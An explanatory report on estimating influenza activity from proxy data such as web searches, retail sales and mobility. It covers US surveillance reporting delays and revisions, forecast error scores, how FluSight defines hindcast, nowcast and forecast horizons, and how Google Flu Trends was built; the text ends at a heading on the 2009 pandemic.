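# Estimating current and near-future influenza from search, sales, mobility and other proxy data

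## Why official influenza figures arrive late and what can stand in for them

Influenza is a viral infection of the airways that spreads through temperate countries every winter. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks it. CDC's *2024–2025 Influenza Season Summary* puts the toll of that severe season at 51 million illnesses, 23 million medical visits, 710,000 hospitalizations and 45,000 deaths. Hospitals and health officials want to know how much influenza there is this week and how much to expect over the next few. Official figures don't show either directly, because they cover a week that has already ended and keep changing after publication. Since the late 2000s, researchers have tried to estimate influenza in the missing weeks from data that arrive sooner, such as web searches and shop sales. An estimate for a week that has ended is called a hindcast,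 one for the current week a nowcast, and one for a later week a forecast.

### What the official figures count

No national surveillance system counts influenza infections. CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* describes a set of partial measures instead.

Until 2021 forecasters mostly predicted influenza-like illness (ILI), defined as a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or sore throat. About 4,000 US clinics and practices, known in many countries as sentinel doctors, report each week how many patients came with ILI and how many came in total. The published figure is the ratio of the two. For the first week of 2015, Delphi's *FluView (ILINet)*, a data guide from a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, lists 31,483 ILI visits out of 771,835, or 4.08 percent. Weighting each state's percentage by its population gives 4.21 percent.

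Influenza-like illness (ILI) requires no laboratory test, so it also includes patients with COVID-19 or another respiratory virus. Before the 2021–22 season, the definition excluded patients whose illness had a known cause other than influenza. CDC then dropped that condition, so the older and newer figures don't measure quite the same thing. The percentage of visits for ILI can also rise around Christmas without any extra illness, because people put off routine appointments and total visits fall.

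Laboratories supply a second measure, the share of respiratory specimens that test positive for influenza. Gibbs (2026) reported in *Map shows where flu cases are surging ahead of Thanksgiving* that this share was 11.8 percent in November 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. A positive test identifies influenza, but the share depends on whom doctors choose to test.

Hospital admissions come closest to a count of confirmed influenza. Nearly all US hospitals must report new inpatients who tested positive at admission or in the 14 days before it. However, admissions cover only severe cases. CDC estimates that about one in 72 influenza illnesses in 2024–25 led to a hospital stay. Emergency department data provide the percentage of visits that end in an influenza diagnosis. About 83 percent of US emergency departments send data, often within 24 hours.

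All of these numbers miss many infections, because people drop out at several steps before they can be counted. Some never feel ill. *Why Was the 2009 Influenza Pandemic in England So Small?* estimates around 18 symptomless infections for every reported case in that pandemic. Many who do feel ill stay at home. In New York City, 40 percent of people with ILI in a household study sought care, according to *Comparison of outpatient medically attended and community‐level influenza‐like illness*. In Shanghai, about 34 percent of influenza cases led to an outpatient visit in 2024–25, according to *Divergent surveillance needs and resource allocation for COVID-19 and influenza*. In Hong Kong, a compact city with doctors close at hand, only about 10 percent of people with ILI did not make an outpatient visit.

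The fraction of ill people who seek care varies from year to year, so a forecaster can't correct for it with a fixed multiplier. *Differences in Regional Patterns of Influenza Activity Across Surveillance Systems* reports that, among volunteers who reported symptoms to the US website Flu Near You, 22 percent of those with ILI sought care in 2015–16, 35 percent in 2016–17 and 29 percent in 2017–18. The same amount of illness could therefore have produced quite different ILI figures in those years. *Disease severity determines health-seeking behaviour amongst individuals with influenza-like illness* found that sicker people were more likely to visit a health service, so sentinel data both undercount illness and over-represent severe cases.

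CDC's season totals are model estimates. *Preliminary Estimated Flu Disease Burden 2025-2026 Flu Season* describes how CDC produces them. CDC takes the rate of confirmed hospitalizations in a network covering about 10 percent of the population, adjusts it for patients who weren't tested and for tests that missed the virus, then multiplies by a ratio of illnesses to hospitalizations from earlier work. Forecasters usually predict a surveillance figure rather than infections, and a model can predict that figure well even when the figure misstates how many people are infected.

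### From first symptom to published figure

Suppose a woman in Ohio wakes with a fever and a cough on Sunday 15 November 2026. If she waits two days to see a doctor, the median in the New York study, her visit is on Tuesday the 17th. CDC counts visits in weeks that run from Sunday to Saturday, so the count for her week stays open until the 21st. Her clinic's report is due on Tuesday the 24th. CDC then compiles the reports and normally publishes on Friday, but this was Thanksgiving week, and its *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) for the week ending 21 November came out on Monday the 30th, fifteen days after her first symptom.

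In an ordinary week, a visit is six to twelve days old when it first enters a published figure. That figure remains the latest until the next release, so on the Thursday before a new report, the most recent published week ended twelve days ago. This is why *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts* (Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky, 2019) puts the delay at one to two weeks. Flu activity can change considerably in that time. The report of 4 December 2026 showed 30 states with high or very high levels of flu-like illness, up from 17 a week earlier (Scripps News, *Interactive*, 2026).

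Some of the delay comes from patients waiting to see a doctor, which no reporting system can change. *A population-based study on healthcare-seeking behaviour of persons with symptoms* reports that in Hong Kong, 65 percent of adults with ILI who saw a doctor did so within two days. It compares this with a US study of adults with influenza, in which 35 percent saw a doctor within two days and 47 percent took three to seven days.

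Official figures are also revised after publication. Reports pass from clinics and laboratories to local health departments, then to states, then to the national agency, and some arrive after the deadline. Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle (2022), in *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling*, found that the first US report held roughly 70 to 90 percent of the eventual total of ILI cases. The initial shortfall can be much larger for other diseases. For dengue in Puerto Rico, only about 5 percent of cases were reported within a week of diagnosis. Revisions can also lower counts, as they often did for Vermont in 2017–18. This can happen, for instance, when the final tally excludes a provider.

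Late reports add to both the ILI visits and the total visits, so a count that is 20 percent short doesn't make the ILI percentage 20 percent too low. The percentage changes only to the extent that clinics that report late differ from those that report on time. Osthus and colleagues still found revisions of up to 25 percent in either direction from the first figure. After ten weeks most values were within 5 percent of the final one, and after forty weeks within 2.5 percent.

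Small revisions to the data can greatly change the answers to some questions, such as when a season peaked. In May 2015, the data for the region that includes New York and New Jersey showed the season peaking at 5.22 percent in the week of 25 January. By March 2018, revisions had moved the peak more than a month earlier, to the week of 21 December, at 5.25 percent.

Earlier figures are less complete. For hospital admissions, CDC releases a preliminary figure on Wednesday, four days after the week ends, and a fuller one on Friday or Saturday. Delphi's *National Healthcare Safety Network Respiratory Hospitalizations* reports that the Wednesday figure tends to be too low, and gives a median difference of 2 percent between the highest and lowest values published for the same week. State influenza data for 2024–25 seem to have been revised more. In Delphi's *Overall takeaways*, which starts from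 figures about four days old, 83 percent of state-week values changed at least once, and nearly half of those changed by a tenth or more. Emergency-visit percentages were steadier, with about 86 percent of the revised values changing by less than a tenth.

Statisticians can partly correct early figures using only past reporting patterns. When a week has no figure yet, forecasters must either extrapolate from the official series or use other data.

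### Proxy signals

A proxy signal is data that comes from outside patient care and diagnosis, rises and falls with influenza, and arrives sooner than the official figures. Emergency visit counts arrive quickly, but they are not proxies because they come from patient care. Each proxy depends on something that infected people do, but other things always affect it too.

| Signal | Link to influenza | What else moves it |
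|---|---|---|
| Web searches | Ill people and their families look up symptoms and remedies | News coverage, worry about an outbreak, changes to the search engine |
| Web page visits | Readers open articles about influenza | News, schoolwork, links from popular pages |
| Shop and pharmacy sales | Households buy medicine, tissues and food for someone ill | Promotions, holidays, stockpiling, other infections |
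| Mobility | Ill people stay at home; travel and mixing spread the virus | Weather, school terms, holidays, changes in which phones supply data |
| Wastewater | Infected people shed virus into sewage | Rain, visitors, differences in how much virus people shed, laboratory methods |

Unlike the other proxies, mobility can be a cause of influenza as well as an effect. Less movement may mean that many people are already ill at home, while more movement may lead to more infections a week or two later. A model has to estimate which relation dominates, and that may change during a season. Wastewater data have the advantage of including people who never see a doctor or never feel ill. They therefore reflect infections more directly than ILI does, but they don't necessarily predict ILI better.

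Sales data may run ahead of official influenza figures mostly because tills record purchases at once, while clinic visits are not counted until the weekly report. People do not seem to buy medicine much sooner than they see a doctor. *Evaluation of Outbreak Detection Performance Using Multi-Stream Syndromic Surveillance for Influenza-Like Illness* reports a survey that asked 1,873 residents of rural Hubei what they would do after falling ill. Of those who would visit a doctor, 92 percent said they would go within two days; of those who would buy medicine, 94 percent said they would do so within two days. The survey recorded intentions in one place, so actual behaviour, there or elsewhere, may differ.

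Proxy data usually can't be checked against records of who was ill. Osthus and colleagues point out that no reference data link internet searches to sick people, so modellers have to infer which searches matter from how well they track the official series. Anything seasonal can track that series without being related to illness. Miliou, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting seasonal influenza using supermarket retail records*, found oranges in the influenza-related shopping baskets of every season they studied. People may well buy oranges for the vitamin C when they are ill, but they may also buy them because oranges are a winter fruit.

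Official figures are still an imperfect standard for judging proxy data. *Cohort Profile*, an account of the Flu Watch study of English households, mentions that media reporting during the 2009 pandemic may have changed who consulted a doctor. News can move the ILI figure and search counts together, so that they agree because of the coverage rather than because of influenza.

### What a proxy has to beat

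Any two series that rise in December and fall in March will correlate, even if they are unrelated. A high correlation with influenza-like illness (ILI) is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is useful. A better test is whether forecasts that use the proxy are more accurate than forecasts made from the official series alone.

The simplest such rival is the persistence baseline, which repeats the last published value: if the newest figure is 3 percent, it predicts 3 percent for every later week. This is hard to beat when influenza changes slowly, and poor when it is rising or falling fast. An autoregressive model does a little more. It predicts the series from its own past values:

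prediction = a + b₁ × (latest value) + b₂ × (value one week earlier) + …

The modeller estimates the coefficients a, b₁, b₂ and so on from earlier data. Two past values are enough for the model to extend a rise or a fall.

Miliou and colleagues used such an autoregressive model as their baseline for Italy, where about 900 sentinel doctors report ILI. Its average error was 9.8 percent one week beyond the last report, and 19.7, 24.2 and 27.8 percent at two, three and four weeks. A proxy can therefore improve the forecast only a little in the first week, but more in later weeks if it still carries information about them.

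The cleanest way to test a proxy is to run the same model with and without it, changing nothing else. The result still depends on which model is used. Osthus and colleagues point out that most earlier work added internet data to fairly simple models, and that gains in those models may not carry over to better ones. In the second year of CDC's forecasting challenge, four of the seven models used internet data, but the two most accurate did not.

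### Measuring the error

Three common measures score a single predicted number. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between prediction and outcome, ignoring direction. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) first divides each distance by the outcome, which allows comparison between places with different levels of illness but makes small misses look large in weeks with little illness. Root mean square error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, so one large miss counts more than several small ones.

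In this invented example, ILI was 2.0 percent in the week before the table begins. Each prediction is made one week ahead, and one model uses search data.

| Week | Outcome (%) | Persistence (%) | Model with searches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| MAE (points) | | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| MAPE | | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| RMSE (points) | | 1.06 | 1.11 |

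The search model tracks the rise almost perfectly but misses the turning point. It does clearly better on MAE and MAPE but worse on RMSE, solely because of its error in week 4. The right measure depends on whether a user minds one bad week more than a run of mediocre ones.

Forecasters increasingly publish ranges as well. In late November 2026 the forecasts from FluSight, the yearly exercise that CDC runs, put national influenza admissions for the week ending 12 December between 10,900 and 41,400. To score a range one has to reward narrowness and punish misses together. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe how. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, so that α is 0.2 for an 80 percent interval. Its score is

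interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval, or 0 if the outcome lies inside)

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K such intervals with the median prediction m. For an outcome y,

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × interval score] ÷ (K + ½)

where the sum runs over the K intervals. Lower is better, and the units are those of the data. With no intervals at all, the WIS is simply the absolute error.

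In week 4, the outcome was 4.0. Suppose the search model gave a median of 6.2 and an 80 percent interval from 5.0 to 7.4. The interval is 2.4 wide and misses the outcome by 1.0, so its interval score is 2.4 + 10 × 1.0 = 12.4. The model's WIS is (½ × 2.2 + 0.1 × 12.4) ÷ 1.5 = 1.56. If persistence, the baseline, gave a median of 5.0 and an interval from 3.5 to 6.5, which contains the outcome, its WIS is (½ × 1.0 + 0.1 × 3.0) ÷ 1.5 = 0.53. Relative WIS is the model's WIS divided by the baseline's. Here it is about 2.9, and any value above 1 means the model did worse than the baseline. If the search model had kept the same median but widened its interval to 3.8 to 8.6, its WIS would have been 1.05, about a third lower.

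FluSight's earlier rounds used versions of a logarithmic score, which depends on the probability that a forecast gave to the outcome or to values close to it. The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, one centred on 60 and a narrower one centred on 80, when the outcome is 190. The first gets the better plain logarithmic score because its wider spread leaves slightly more probability at 190. The second gets the better WIS, 88.9 against 105.3, because it is nearer to the outcome, which also made it the better warning for someone planning hospital beds. These WIS values are the corrected ones from Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022), *Correction*.

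### Data as first published

Most tests of proxy signals are retrospective, meaning that the researcher forecasts several past seasons as if they had not yet happened. The easiest way to do this is to download today's version of the official series, which forecasters at the time did not have. They had the figures as first published, which were still incomplete for the most recent weeks, the ones a forecast relies on most.

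In another invented example, the final ILI figures for three successive weeks are 3.0, 3.6 and 4.3 percent, and a model predicts the third week by assuming that growth continues at the same rate as between the first two. With final data, it predicts 3.6 × (3.6 ÷ 3.0) = 4.32 percent, very close to the actual 4.3. If the second week was first reported as 3.1 percent, the same model predicts 3.1 × (3.1 ÷ 3.0) = 3.2 percent. The input is 14 percent too low, but the prediction is about 26 percent too low because the model uses the low figure for both the level and the growth rate.

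A fair test uses only the data available on each past date and scores the model's estimates against the settled values. Delphi's archive of old versions of the US data makes this possible. Osthus and colleagues used it for the seasons from 2012–13 to 2016–17 and scored estimates against the figures as of 2 March 2018, almost 42 weeks after the last week in their data was first reported. The proxy data should also be as they were on each date, which is harder to achieve. Google computed the search volumes in that study from a random sample, so a second download would not return identical numbers. The researchers collected them in early 2018, after all the seasons had ended.

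Testing on final data makes any model that uses recent official figures, including a baseline, look more accurate than it would have been in real time. An autoregressive model depends on the latest value more than a search-based model does, so such a test can understate a proxy's usefulness as well as overstate it. Final data also hide temporary problems that forecasters faced. During the 2024–25 season, Arizona's entire history of influenza admissions dropped by half in two releases and then returned to its earlier level. The final series does not show the drop, but anyone forecasting for Arizona in those weeks had to decide whether to trust the lower figures.

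## How hindcasts, nowcasts and forecasts are told apart

An influenza estimate is a forecast if its target week, the week whose influenza activity it describes, comes after the current week, the week in which someone makes the estimate. It is a nowcast if the two weeks are the same and a hindcast if the target week has already passed. An estimate for the second week of January is therefore a forecast on New Year's Day, a nowcast during that second week and a hindcast after it ends, even if the model and the number stay the same.

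Hindcasts include estimates for weeks that have an official figure that is not yet final. Some authors call hindcasts "backcasts", and many use "forecast" for hindcasts and nowcasts too.

### Counting from the last report or from today

Modellers number their target weeks from one of two starting points. Some count from the latest week with a published official figure. Others count from the current week. Let L be the last published week, C the current week and T the target week. Then

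k = T − L (horizon from the last report)

h = T − C (horizon from the current week)

d = C − L (data gap)

Subtracting the data gap from k gives (T − L) − (C − L) = T − C, so

h = k − d

An estimate is a hindcast if h is negative, a nowcast if h is zero and a forecast if h is positive. Suppose it is now week 12 and the official figures run to week 10, so they lag by two weeks (d = 2). An estimate for week 11 is one week past the official figures (k = 1) and one week before the present (h = −1), so it is a hindcast. An estimate for week 12 is a nowcast (k = 2, h = 0), and one for week 13 is a forecast (k = 3, h = 1).

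The data gap, d, is one more than the number of finished weeks without a figure. In this example, week 12 is still running and only week 11 is finished without a figure, so d is 2. A "one-week lag" may mean either a data gap of one week or one finished week without a figure.

The gap can also change within a week. CDC's ILI figures normally come out on Friday, so d is 2 from Sunday to Thursday, falls to 1 on Friday, and returns to 2 on Sunday when a new week begins. A model that always predicts the first unpublished week therefore makes a hindcast on Thursday and a nowcast on Friday. While d is 1, every finished week already has a figure, so the only possible hindcasts are estimates of those figures after revision.

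### Three meanings of "one week ahead"

The phrase "one week ahead" sounds like a forecast, but it has named all three kinds of estimate in large US forecasting exercises.

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, FluSight teams predicted ILI one, two, three and four weeks beyond the latest published data. Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*, put the reporting delay at two weeks. The "one week ahead" target was therefore a hindcast of the week before the forecast, and "two weeks ahead" was the current week. The other two targets covered the following two weeks, so a health department got at most two weeks' warning.

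In 2021–22 CDC replaced ILI with hospital admissions for confirmed influenza as its forecasting target, because the pandemic had changed who went to a doctor and COVID-19 patients were adding to the ILI figures. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis and colleagues, 2024) describes the first two seasons with the new target. Hospitals then reported daily, and a day's admissions could be published the next day, so d fell to 1. The first deadline in the evaluation was Monday 21 February 2022, and its "one week ahead" target was the week ending Saturday 26 February, so a "one week ahead" estimate was now a nowcast of the current week.

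In the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a similar US exercise, the meaning of "one week ahead" depended on the day the forecast was made. For a forecast made on Sunday or Monday, it meant the week that had just begun. From Tuesday to Saturday, it meant the following week, presumably because too much of the current one had passed. FluSight adapted its own *Data submission instructions* from this hub's, but when it moved its deadline to Tuesday in January 2023, it continued to define "one week ahead" as the current week.

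| Exercise | "One week ahead" means | h | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FluSight, ILI seasons | Last week | −1 | Hindcast |
| FluSight, 2021–22 and 2022–23 | Current week | 0 | Nowcast |
| COVID-19 Forecast Hub, Tuesday to Saturday | Next week | 1 | Forecast |

CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* describes the main target as admissions in the current week and up to three weeks in the future. Teams had predicted the same four weeks since 2021–22, but these were previously called "one to four weeks ahead" and numbered 1–4 instead of 0–3.

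Comparing results across these seasons requires converting the horizon labels first. A "two weeks ahead" score from 2017–18 corresponds to a "one week ahead" score from 2022–23 and a horizon 0 score from 2023–24, because all three are for nowcasts. Even then, the scores aren't directly comparable. In their review of ten seasons, *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) used a logarithmic score for the ILI seasons and a version of relative WIS for the hospital seasons.

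### The Italian calendar

Miliou and colleagues, who estimated Italian ILI using supermarket sales, count k from the last report. They call k = 1 a hindcast, k = 2 a nowcast and anything above 2 a forecast. Since h = k − d and a nowcast has h = 0, their labels imply d = 2.

They nevertheless describe the official data as one week late. The two statements agree if "one week" means the time between the end of a week and the publication of its figure. During the following week, figures would then be missing for both the week just finished and the current week, so d would be 2.

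Their worked example comes from April 2015 and uses Italian surveillance weeks, which run from Monday to Sunday. The ILI data end on Sunday 12 April, the sales data end on Sunday 19 April, and the first target is the week of 13–19 April. Sales for that week are incomplete until the shops close on the 19th, so the earliest practical day for the estimate is Monday 20 April. The current week is then 20–26 April, which makes the first target a hindcast, as their definition requires. The targets at k = 2, 3 and 4 are the weeks ending on 26 April, 3 May and 10 May. Italy usually stops publishing ILI figures at the end of April, so nobody could have checked the last two against official data.

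Other parts of the paper fit this reading less well. Its example uses the label "2015–15" for both the forecasting week and the target week, 13–19 April. If the forecasting week is the week in which the forecast is made, the target is the current week, d is 1, and k = 1 is a nowcast. The number 15 is also confusing because, under the international standard for numbering weeks, week 15 of 2015 is 6–12 April, the last week with ILI data, and 13–19 April is week 16. The paper's labels match a count that starts from the first Monday in January.

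The letter t also has two meanings. With the coefficients left out, the paper's main equation has this form:

ILI in week t + k = a weighted sum of ILI in weeks t, t − 1, … and sales in weeks t + 1, t, t − 1, …

Here t is the last week with ILI data, and sales reach one week further. The accompanying text instead has ILI data up to week t − 1 and sales up to week t, so that t is the last week with sales. With that meaning in the equation, k = 1 would point to 20–26 April. The dated example settles this point in favour of the equation, because it pairs k = 1 with 13–19 April. (The paper also uses the letter h for the number of past weeks in the model, which has nothing to do with the h used here.)

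On balance, d = 2 is the better reading because it agrees with the paper's explicit definitions and with the need for a full week of sales. With d = 2, the paper's estimates "up to 4 weeks ahead" reach two weeks beyond the current week.

### The FluSight calendar

FluSight now counts from the current week. Under the rules in CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026*, teams submit their predictions by 11 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday. The reference date is the Saturday that ends the same week, and

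target end date = reference date + 7h days

According to CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), the hospital data on Wednesday 11 November 2026 ran to Saturday 7 November. The reference date was Saturday 14 November, so horizons 0, 1 and 2 ended on 14, 21 and 28 November. CDC showed these three weeks to the public and expected between 8,300 and 34,400 admissions in the last one. The 2025–26 rules also allow horizon 3, which would end on 5 December.

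Since d is 1 here, k is h + 1, so CDC can describe horizons 0 to 3 as the four weeks after the latest data.

| h | Kind of estimate | Italy, estimate made 20–26 April 2015 (d = 2) | United States, estimate made 11 November 2026 (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | | 6–12 April, k = 0: latest ILI figure | |
| −1 | Hindcast | 13–19 April, k = 1: sales data but no ILI figure | 1–7 November, k = 0: latest admissions figure, still open to revision |
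| 0 | Nowcast | 20–26 April, k = 2 | 8–14 November, k = 1 |
| 1 | Forecast | 27 April–3 May, k = 3 | 15–21 November, k = 2 |
| 2 | Forecast | 4–10 May, k = 4 | 22–28 November, k = 3 |
| 3 | Forecast | | 29 November–5 December, k = 4 |

Teams may also submit an estimate for h = −1, the week that has just ended, but CDC excludes it from its summary scores and charts. CDC releases that week's admissions on the day of the deadline, so a team could score very well by copying the published number. CDC still encourages these estimates because they can reveal poor calibration, meaning that a model's ranges don't contain the outcome as often as they should. If a model's 80 percent ranges for last week miss the published figure in half the states, its ranges for the coming weeks are probably too narrow as well.

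The published figure for the last week is not final, though. According to CDC's forecast page, on 11 November 2026 fewer than 80 percent of US hospitals had reported complete data for the week ending 7 November, and the same was true within 30 states. An estimate of that week's final count would still have been a real hindcast. In most weeks, a hindcast is less useful. Mathis and colleagues found that 94 percent of revisions to state and territory counts in 2021–22, and 83 percent in 2022–23, changed the count by fewer than ten admissions.

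CDC's newer COVID-19 Forecast Hub uses a similar system, with horizons from −1 (the preceding week) to 3. *Submission Format*, a guide for a European influenza hub, sets horizons from −1 to 4 and a Wednesday deadline. However, the European hub's weeks end on Sunday, the day FluSight's weeks begin.

### FluSight's other targets

Weekly admissions are FluSight's main target. Since October 2025, teams have also been able to predict the share of emergency department visits with an influenza diagnosis for the same weeks. The data for this target also run to the previous Saturday, so d is 1.

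Another optional target is the direction of change in admissions, in five categories from "large decrease" to "large increase". CDC mixes the two ways of counting here, because it labels each target with h but measures the change from the last reported week, which ends seven days before the reference date. The change at h = 0 therefore covers one week, and the change at h = 3 covers four. CDC's formula next to this rule instead subtracts the admission rate for the reference date. That would make every change at h = 0 equal to zero, so the written rule must be the intended one.

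Predictions of the height and timing of the season's peak have no fixed horizon. In October, such a prediction is a forecast made months ahead. By March it is usually a hindcast, though it can still be wrong because a data revision may move the peak to another week. CDC asks teams to keep submitting these predictions all season, even after they think the peak has passed. Four to six weeks before the peak, the combined model that Reich and colleagues ran in 2017–18 gave a probability of only about 5 percent to the eventual peak height, to within half a percentage point of ILI. From the peak week onward it gave more than 70 percent, mostly because the peak was no longer in the future.

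### Evidence, error and use

A hindcast rests on the most evidence because the target week is over. Proxy data can cover all seven days, and some official reports may already be in. The course of the epidemic up to that point is fixed, even if nobody has measured it fully. The estimate is still uncertain because it depends on how the proxy relates to the official series that week and how much the official figure will be revised.

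A nowcast is made before its week ends, using data from at most part of that week. On Wednesday morning, only three full days of a week that began on Sunday have passed, so an estimate for the whole week is partly a forecast of the other four. The proxy data may end even earlier. In the Italian example, the sales data end on 19 April, so the nowcast for 20–26 April uses no sales from its own week.

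A forecast has no data from the week it predicts. A proxy can still help by giving a more accurate estimate of how much influenza there is now, or by recording behaviour that changes a week or more before the official figures do. Forecasting also adds sources of error, such as a school holiday or a change in how many people mix indoors, and errors in the growth rate compound. If influenza is growing by 10 percent a week and a model uses 20 percent, its prediction is 9 percent too high after one week and 42 percent too high after four. In 2022–23, the 95 percent ranges of FluSight's combined forecast contained the outcome 86 percent of the time for the current week but 78 percent of the time for three weeks later, according to Mathis and colleagues.

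Forecasters can also use a hindcast as an input. *Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness* estimated the missing week of US ILI from searches and other online data, added the estimate to the end of the official series and ran its forecasting models on the longer series. A target three weeks beyond the last report is then only two weeks beyond the end of the series. However, the models may treat the estimate as data. If it is 10 percent too high, a model that extends the series from there also starts 10 percent too high.

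The horizon k measures how far a model that relies on official data must extrapolate, and h measures how much time a health department has to act. A forecast with k = 3 gives one week's notice in the Italian calendar and two in FluSight's. Faster official reporting can therefore add a week of warning without any improvement in the model, and a good proxy can make up for some of the difference where reporting is slow.

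A health department can use a hindcast to judge whether the season has started or peaked while the official figures are still missing or incomplete. A nowcast suits decisions that take effect at once, such as a public warning or advice to doctors on testing. Staff rosters, extra beds and orders of medicine take longer to arrange, so planners need a forecast for them, even though its range is wider. The upper end of CDC's forecast range for the week ending 28 November 2026 was about four times the lower end. That is wide for planning hospital beds, but even a precise estimate for the week just ended would have come too late for someone who needs ten days to arrange cover.

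### Other meanings of the words

Many influenza papers use "nowcast" for what this report calls a hindcast. Osthus and colleagues define it as the estimate that fills the gap left by the reporting lag, which they set to one week. Their nowcast is therefore always the target at k = 1, whether or not that week has ended. *Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods* uses the word for a week that is over but has no published figure. *Configuring tasks*, from the documentation for the forecasting software Hubverse, gives nowcasts as its example of horizons in the past. This usage makes some sense, because when official data stop two weeks ago, estimating last week is a large part of finding out where things stand now.

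In a second usage, a nowcast estimates a full count from a partial one. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* arranges cases in a table with a row for each week of illness and a column for each week of reporting delay. Recent rows have gaps because some reports have yet to arrive, and nowcasting predicts the missing entries. In the paper's ILI example for 8 June 2015, the table covers 27 weeks and delays of up to 26 weeks. Nearly all of those 27 weeks had ended, so in the terms used here the method mostly produces hindcasts. It needs only a record of how reports arrived in the past, not a proxy signal.

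"Hindcast" has another meaning in weather forecasting, where it is a run of a forecasting model on past dates. ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, runs its monthly forecasting model for the same calendar day in earlier years and stores the results with the corresponding real-time forecast. Retrospective tests of influenza models are similar. The teams in the study by Reich and colleagues produced weekly predictions for seven past seasons, using only data available at the time as far as possible, and the researchers used the results to set each model's weight.

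An estimate in a retrospective test is classified as if it had been made on the simulated date. A prediction for the last week of January 2015 from data available on 5 January 2015 is a forecast, even if someone computed it in 2018.

To classify a result with an unclear label, a reader can look for the last week of official data, the last week of proxy data and the target week. If the paper doesn't give the date of the estimate, the last day of proxy data is the earliest date it could have been made. That is usually enough to tell whether "one week ahead" was still in the future when the estimate was made.

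## Google Flu Trends: estimating influenza from searches alone

In 2006 Gunther Eysenbach published the first study to link Google searches to influenza. He had no access to search logs, so he used an advertisement that appeared when Canadians searched for "flu" or "flu symptoms". Clicks on the advertisement rose and fell with the influenza cases reported for the following week. Two years later, Polgreen and colleagues found that Yahoo searches containing "flu" or "influenza" tracked laboratory results and deaths over several years. In both studies, the researchers chose the search terms themselves.

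A team at Google had the full search logs and could use a computer to choose the search terms. Its system, Google Flu Trends, opened to the public in November 2008 and eventually covered 29 countries. For most of the years it ran, the system used official flu figures only to build its model, so once a season began, its estimates depended on searches alone.

### From 50 million queries to one number

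Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) describe the original US model in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They began with the 50 million most common search queries in the country. They counted each exact string of words as a separate query, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" were different. For each query, they divided the number of times people in a place searched for it each week by the total number of searches there that week. This share doesn't rise merely because more people use Google.

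Next they tested how well each query alone could reproduce the official percentage of visits for ILI. They had 128 weeks of data from each of nine US regions, covering four winters from 2003 to 2007. For each query and region, they fitted a line to 96 of the weeks, used it to estimate the other 32, and measured the correlation between those estimates and the official figures. They did this four times, leaving out a different 32 weeks each time, which gave 36 correlations per query across the nine regions.

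A query's score was the average of its 36 correlations after Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), which stretches the scale near 1. Going from a correlation of 0.90 to 0.95 raises z about five times as much as going from 0.50 to 0.55. Using nine regions also made chance matches less likely, because a query had to follow nine somewhat different curves to score well.

To decide how many queries to keep, the team added them to a combined total one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and checked the fit on left-out weeks after each addition. The fit was best with the top 45. All of these had some connection with influenza, though many concerned complications, remedies or related diseases. Among the next 55 queries, 19 were unrelated to influenza, including searches about high school basketball, and these 19 made up more than half of the search volume for the 55. The fit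 fell steeply when the 81st query, "oscar nominations", was added.

The final model has one explanatory variable:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits for ILI, Q is the combined share of searches that use the 45 queries, and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and using it keeps every estimate between 0 and 100 percent. If β₁ is 1 and the 45 queries go from 0.1 to 0.2 percent of all searches, the estimated odds of an ILI visit also double, which raises an estimate of 2.0 percent to 3.9 percent. The estimate rises by the same amount whether the extra searches come from ill people or from worried ones.

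The 45 queries had no individual weights, so a common query influenced the total more than a rare one, even if the rare one was a better sign of illness.

### A strong test on one season

The team had held out 42 weeks of data per region, from March 2007 to May 2008. For those weeks, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, with a low of 0.92 among the nine regions. For Utah, the one state they checked, the correlation was 0.90. This was a proper test on unseen data, but it covered little more than one ordinary winter. Ginsberg and colleagues also didn't compare the model with predictions based on past official figures, so the test could not show how much the search data added.

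They reported that the estimates came one to two weeks before CDC's. On Monday 3 March 2008, for example, the model indicated that ILI in the Mid-Atlantic region had peaked in the week of 17 February and was falling sharply, which CDC's figures later confirmed. For a finished week, however, the lead was usually five days. According to Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Google finalized each week's estimate on the Sunday after the week ended, and CDC usually published its figure that Friday. Only the daily estimates made before a week ended could be more than a week ahead.

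Google Flu Trends estimated influenza only up to the current week. The team considered including a time lag between searches and visits but decided against it, so the model produced nowcasts and, once a week had ended, hindcasts.

The paper also warned that the main danger was anxious but healthy people searching for the same terms during a pandemic, which might push the estimates too high. In the first pandemic that tested the system, the estimates were too low.

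### The missed wave of 2009

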